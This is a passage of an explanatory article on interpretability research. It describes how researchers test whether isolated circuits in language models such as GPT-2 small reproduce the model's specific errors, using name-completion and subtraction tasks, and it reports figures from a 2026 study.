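Phan and colleagues studied how models recover from errors rather than what causes them, and a feature can affect one without affecting the other. If a model writes 124 and then usually corrects itself, suppressing its self-correction will increase the number of final answers of 124, even if the suppressed feature has nothing to do with borrowing. Suppressing that feature should also increase answers of 184, so a researcher can identify a self-correction feature by testing several malrules.

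### Reproducing the model's own errors

Researchers can also test a circuit instead of changing one feature. A circuit is the set of model parts that they think produces a behaviour, and they isolate it to check whether it behaves like the whole model. In one common version, mean ablation, they replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over other texts.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce both a model's correct answers and its errors. One task was to complete sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The correct answer is Sara, but GPT-2 small, an early language model, sometimes prefers Courtney. Under mean ablation, four circuits made the same choice as the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4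 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong.

Errors might be harder to reproduce because the model makes them by narrow margins, so that any small change could reverse the choice. To check, the researchers compared errors with correct choices made by equally narrow margins. A well-known circuit that other researchers had mapped by hand still reproduced 95 percent of the correct choices but only 15 percent of the errors. On some other tasks, narrow margins explained much of the gap.

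Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing parts of the hand-mapped circuit. They used 63 rules to add attention heads at particular positions in the sentence and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The model got 225 of those prompts wrong.

| Circuit | Correct choices matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 14.2% |
| With the selected heads | 98.9% | 75.1% |
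| With random heads (median) | not given | 29.3% |
| Original, with a fixed push towards the wrong name | 98.9% | 20.4% |

The selected heads recovered 137 errors. Overall agreement with the model rose only from 98.6 to 98.7 percent because errors are so rare, so that figure alone barely shows the improvement.

An experiment on the added heads also suggested why the model goes wrong. The researchers replaced the information these heads received from the original object, such as "bone", with information from the word "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases, even though the object has no bearing on who receives it.

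Reproducing exact errors is a stronger test than preserving accuracy because any circuit that does the task correctly will preserve accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 subtractions right and follows a malrule on the other 10. A circuit that always subtracts correctly agrees with the model 90 percent of the time but reproduces none of its errors. A circuit that also matches the errors would have to give 124 for 408 − 384 and 263 for 305 − 142.

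The test is harder in subtraction than in the task with names. That task offers only two names, so it has one possible wrong answer, whereas a subtraction problem has hundreds. Zhang and colleagues included subtraction with answers from 0 to 99, but the model made only 56 errors on the 1,000 test problems, and the researchers did not sort them by malrule.

A circuit can still reproduce a model's errors for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues gave one circuit a fixed preference for certain answer letters on a set of multiple-choice science questions. The share of errors it matched rose from 38.5 to 62.8 percent, although the added preference did not explain how the model chose its answers. They therefore consider exact error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test.

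The same limit applies to malrules, even when one matches all of the model's answers. One circuit might never reduce the next column after borrowing, while another reduces it and later adds the 1 back. Both would give the same answer to every subtraction problem, including 124 for 408 − 384. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look inside the model for the 3 that results from reducing the 4, and check whether changing it alters the answer's hundreds digit.
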